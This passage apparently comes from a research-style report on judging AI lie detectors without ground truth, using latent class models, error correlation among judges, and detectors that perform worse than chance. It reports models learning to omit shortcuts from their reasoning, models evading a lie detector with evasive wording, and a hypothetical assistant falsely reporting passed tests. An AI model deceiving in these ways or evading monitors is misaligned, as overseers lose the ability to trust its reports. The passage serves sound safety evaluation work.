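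Models may also agree because they favour certain positions in a list of options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) allowed for this by calculating how often two models would match if each chose each wrong option at its usual rate. The test compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
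|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The result for Opus could be due to chance, and Ding calls the whole comparison exploratory. A few of the questions may also have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would make models that all gave the right answer appear to share an error.

These figures don't apply directly to lie detectors. A detector that outputs only yes or no can be wrong about a given reply in only one way, so two detectors that are both wrong about it always agree. The relevant figure for a latent class model is how often both detectors are wrong about the same reply.

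*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often nine language models from seven families made the same errors. The models judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

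A formula from survey sampling converts the average correlation r among n judges into an effective number of independent judges:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For Kohli's nine judges, the effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/r, which is about 2.6. The effective number was also low within each true class (1.9 to 2.4), where conditional independence has to hold. The Dawid–Skene model did slightly worse than a majority vote, with 70.7% of its verdicts right against 72.0%, and both fell well short of the roughly 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. On another of Kohli's datasets, the model did slightly better than the majority, with 89.5% against 88.7%.

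More accurate judges may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
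| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The eleven judges have a higher effective number because frontier and small models shared few errors (a correlation of 0.07). The larger panel was still less accurate, with a majority vote that was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model panel. Hossain and colleagues also checked whether the frontier models shared errors simply because they failed on hard items. Adjusting for how difficult the small models found each item hardly changed the correlation between the frontier models' errors. A latent class model that accounts for item difficulty might therefore not remove the dependence.

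Suppose three judges are each right 92% of the time, any two have an error correlation of 0.56, and the two possible answers are equally common. The three-test formulas would then estimate each judge's error rate at 3.4%, when it is actually 8%.

### Asking one judge ten times

Developers often query the same judge repeatedly, which is easier than finding new ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) tested whether such repeated ratings are independent. Seven open-weight models judged ten times whether each answer to a reasoning question was correct. The tests used three prompts and two sets of questions, one easier than the other. On the easier set, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the most consistent judge on that set, doubling the ratings to twenty would have raised the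 figure only from 1.116 to 1.123.

A judge that gives the same wrong verdict ten times appears reliable under a latent class model that assumes independence. Zhang and Martinez fitted such a model in 42 settings (seven judges, three prompts and two sets of questions) and compared its estimates with human labels. The model underestimated the judge's total error (the false-positive rate plus the miss rate) in all 42 settings, by a median of 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate contained the true value.

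They then added a parameter for the correlation between ratings of the same item. On the easier set, the new intervals contained the true false-positive rate in 19 of 21 settings, but mainly because they were so wide, averaging 53 percentage points. This model needs at least five ratings per item, while the simpler one needs three.

### Shared errors among lie detectors

All of this evidence concerns answers and ratings, and lie detectors that aren't language models may behave differently. Researchers could test this directly by running several detectors on the same labelled replies and counting how many lies, and how many honest replies, each combination of detectors flagged. If anyone has published such a table for lie detectors, or fitted a latent class model to them, it is hard to find. Cooney and colleagues ran four detectors on the same replies, but their main results give each detector's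 accuracy separately. They have released their data, model organisms and trained detectors, so someone else could compile the table.

Their detectors work in different ways, which should prevent some shared errors. For example, the wording of a reply can mislead a judge when the activations still reveal the lie. But the two probes and the classifier on answer probabilities have a lot in common. Cooney and colleagues trained all three on models instructed to lie, tuned them on the same set of prompted lies, and set their thresholds using the same ordinary replies. If all three learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, they would all miss lies that a model told without one.

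Detectors can also share errors because some kinds of lie are harder to catch than others. Suppose that two unrelated detectors each catch 75% of lies about trivia but only 5% of lies about a secret, that their errors are independent within each kind, and that a test contains equal numbers of both kinds. Each detector then catches 40% of all the lies. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would catch the same lie 16% of the time. Instead, both catch it 28% of the time, a correlation of 0.51. This could happen in practice, because two of Cooney and colleagues' detectors did well on lies about trivia but little better than guessing on lies about the user's gender.

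If the developer knows which kind each lie would be, they can solve this particular problem by analysing the kinds separately. Otherwise, the latent class model will tend to underestimate how often the language model lies and overestimate what share of those lies the detectors catch.

### Accuracy that changes with the population

A developer with only two detectors might use Hui and Walter's method, applying both to a set of prompted lies and a set of replies from a model trained to lie. The method requires each detector to be as accurate on one set as on the other, which is unlikely because Cooney and colleagues' detectors did much worse on trained lies.

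In an invented example, a probe catches 80% of prompted lies but 30% of trained ones, while a judge catches 70% of both. Their errors are independent, and each has the same false-positive rate in both sets.

| | True value, prompted set | True value, trained set | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, probe | 80% | 30% | 97% |
| Sensitivity, judge | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| False-positive rate, probe | 5% | 5% | 5% |
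| False-positive rate, judge | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Prevalence of lies, prompted set | 50% | – | 41% |
| Prevalence of lies, trained set | – | 20% | 5% |

The probe misses most of the trained lies, but the method can fit the probe's few positives only if it estimates that the trained model rarely lies. It therefore rates the probe's sensitivity as nearly perfect and counts many of the judge's correct verdicts as false positives. A developer who relied on these estimates would trust the probe over the judge and miss three-quarters of the lies.

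Comparisons between different kinds of prompted lies may not be reliable either. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, researchers trained probes on replies in which a model instructed to deceive gave the wrong answer about whether a statement was true. With the most data and the fullest access to the model's activations, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the same kind and 0.67 on other kinds. Adding training examples tended to raise the score on the same kind and slightly lower it on other kinds.

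On one of the other kinds, where a model under pressure over a harmful topic gave a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the probes for two models did no better than chance (0.49 and 0.47). Some of the labels may be wrong, because Cooney and colleagues found many doubtful ones in this type of data. But even if every label they doubted were wrong, a perfect detector would still score about 0.77, so mislabelling alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

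Constant accuracy is a more plausible assumption when the populations differ in how often a model lies but not in how it lies. In a game like Jayabahu's, where a model tells allies the truth and lies to rivals, researchers could include more rivals in one group of conversations than in another, and the type of lie would stay the same. This is harder to arrange outside the laboratory. A developer might compare tasks that give a model little reason to lie with tasks that give it a strong one, but a model with a stronger reason to lie may also lie more carefully.

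### More than two classes

Replies may not divide neatly into lies and honest statements. A model may have no belief about a city it never learned about, or it may hold a belief in one conversation but not in another. Belief can also come in degrees, as it seemed to in Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing models.

A latent class model with two classes has to group unclear cases with one class or the other, and which one can depend on the choice of detectors. Suppose that 10,000 replies include 1,000 clear lies, 1,000 false statements that a model makes in character, and 8,000 honest statements. Each probe flags 90% of both the clear lies and the in-character statements, and 10% of the honest ones. Each judge recognises role-play, so it flags 70% of the clear lies but only 10% of the in-character statements, and it also flags 10% of the honest ones. The detectors' errors are independent within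 each of the three groups.

| Estimate | Two probes and a judge | A probe and two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity, probe | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate, probe | 10% | 19% |
| Sensitivity, judge | 40% | 70% |
| False-positive rate, judge | 10% | 10% |

The two-class model fits both panels perfectly. In the panel with two probes and a judge, its "lie" class includes statements made in character, so the judge appears to miss most lies. In the panel with two judges and a probe, the class contains only the clear lies, so the probe appears to give many false alarms. Each set of estimates is correct for one definition of lying, but the developer never chose a definition. Adding a third probe to the first panel would make it look more thorough without revealing this problem.

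By Kruskal's condition, a larger mixed panel of three probes and three judges would be enough to identify all three groups, as long as errors are independent within each group. The developer would still have to argue that one group consists of lies and another of role-play, which requires the kind of evidence psychologists use for construct validation.

### Detectors that do worse than chance

Researchers exclude the mirror solution by assuming that the tests beat chance. That assumption can fail badly for lie detectors. Jayabahu's probe ranked nearly every lie as more honest than the truth after the setting changed. Anyone who assumed that this probe beat chance would choose the mirror solution, and the latent class model would then label lies as honest and honest replies as lies.

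If just one detector in a panel inverts, its negative covariance with the others reveals this, provided that the errors are independent. The data don't reveal an inversion shared by all the detectors. A shared inversion is possible, because all seven of Zhang and Martinez's judges accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones on the harder questions when they had no reference answer. The latent class model, restricted to better-than-chance solutions, then ranked the answers worse than chance.

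The estimated prevalence can sometimes help identify the correct solution. If 5% of replies are lies, the mirror solution gives a prevalence of 95%, which most developers would find hard to believe. If half of the replies in a test set are lies, both solutions give the same prevalence, so prevalence can't distinguish them.

Verified cases are more dependable. If a detector flags 90% of lies and 10% of honest replies, the majority result from three randomly chosen, verified replies will correctly show, 97% of the time, whether a flag points to a lie or to honesty. More verified replies are needed if the detector barely separates lies from honest replies. Zhang and Martinez used five to seven labelled items with judges that weak, and the fitted model still ranked the answers in reverse order in 6 of 15 attempts.

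### When the model adapts to the test

A blood test doesn't change a patient's blood so that it produces a different result. Exceptions in medicine usually involve the disease spreading. In 2006, Swedish laboratories discovered a variant of chlamydia that lacked the stretch of DNA that some common tests detected. People who had it tested negative, went untreated and could pass it on.

With AI models, developers can cause a similar change without meaning to, because they train models by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, and the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If these are shares of all the shortcuts taken,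 the sensitivity of a judge that caught every admitted shortcut and no others would have dropped from 89% to 64%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Training against a lie detector can have a similar effect. The detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) gave deceptive replies a lie probability above 99.9% even when they were in a foreign language or in verse. But after training with the detector, some of the model's false replies used evasive wording or partial truths, and these got much lower scores. The researchers conclude that such training is safest when the detector is very accurate and the training keeps the model close to an honest reference model.

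A latent class model may not reveal that training has made some lies indistinguishable from honest replies. Suppose 20% of an AI's replies are lies and three detectors err independently. Training then changes half of the lies so that every detector responds to them exactly as it does to honest replies.

| | Before training | After training (true) | After training (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of lies | 20% | 20% | 10% |
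| Sensitivity, detector 1 | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, detector 2 | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Sensitivity, detector 3 | 70% | 40% | 70% |

The false-positive rates are 10%, 20% and 10% throughout. The latent class model fits perfectly before and after training. A developer would conclude that the detectors work as well as before and that training has halved the lying, even though the AI still lies as often as it did.

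### Faking on questionnaires

Psychologists have long had to deal with people who react to a test. A job applicant may claim to be more organised than they are, and someone seeking compensation may exaggerate their symptoms. If they distort every answer, the answers agree with one another and look reliable. Many of the Maryland graduates in Spencer's example gave consistently false answers, so the latent class model underestimated how often graduates concealed low grades.

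Some questionnaires include items meant to catch such people. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a widely used personality test, contains statements about small faults that nearly everyone has, such as sometimes getting angry. Someone who denies most of them is probably describing themselves too favorably. But a person who knows what these items are for can admit to a few small faults and still lie about the rest.

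AI developers have a harder problem in one respect. An applicant has to guess which answers will make a good impression, but training can try a huge number of replies and reinforce whichever ones avoid the penalty. The model can therefore learn to evade the detector without understanding it or intending to fool it.

Developers have options that psychologists lack. They can keep a copy of the model from before training and give both versions the same tasks. They can also keep one detector out of training and check whether it starts to disagree with the detectors they trained with. This works only if the reserved detector responds to something that training did not change. A second judge that reads the same written reasoning would probably miss the same shortcuts, because the reasoning doesn't mention them.

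Cooney and colleagues didn't test this risk, because they didn't train any model to evade their detectors. They suggest this as the next step, with one team building models that lie undetected and another trying to catch them.

### The most favourable conditions

The methods have the best chance of working when a developer studies one model on one type of task, uses detectors that work differently from one another, and can verify some of the cases. Suppose a coding assistant reports whether its program passed a set of tests, and the developer wants to know how often these reports are false. The developer could use an activation probe, a frontier model that reads the assistant's reasoning, and a small open-weight model that reads only the final report. None of the three was used in training the assistant. The developer can check any report against the server's logs, which record what happened.

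This setting avoids several of the earlier difficulties. A test either passed or failed, so there are two real classes. The reports come from a single population, which is enough with three detectors. A few checked reports would show whether the detectors beat chance. Independence remains doubtful, since a confusing test result could mislead all three detectors, but the developer can use the checked reports to measure the dependence between detectors. In Kohli's data, the effective number of judges stabilized after about 200 labelled items.

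False reports may be rare, though. If 5% of reports are false, a random sample of 200 would contain only about ten false ones, too few to show whether the detectors miss the same ones. The developer could check flagged reports at a higher rate and weight the results to correct for this, but would also have to check some reports that no detector flagged.

Checking a small number of items can greatly improve the estimate of prevalence. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the labels of 10% of items, the average error in the prevalence fell from 12 to 3 percentage points where the judges did better than chance, and from 27 to 4 where they didn't. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the labelled items to have about the same proportion of correct answers as the full set. The labels didn't help sort the remaining items. They also point out that a developer who wants only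 the overall rate can estimate it from a random verified sample with fewer assumptions. A latent class model is more useful when the developer also needs a probability for each report or an error rate for each detector.

The logs show whether a report is false, but not whether the assistant believed it. A record that the assistant had opened the failing result just before reporting success would be good evidence that it did not believe the report. Many other lies leave no such record, especially lies about a model's own goals. For those lies, the developer might have to assume a minimum accuracy for the detectors and report a range. The evidence for that minimum would have to come from lies that are easier to verify.

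Using another language model's verdicts in place of the logs would bring back the problem of shared errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Similarly, a detector that makes the same mistakes as the judging model would look more accurate than it is, and one that catches lies the judging model misses would appear to be giving false alarms.
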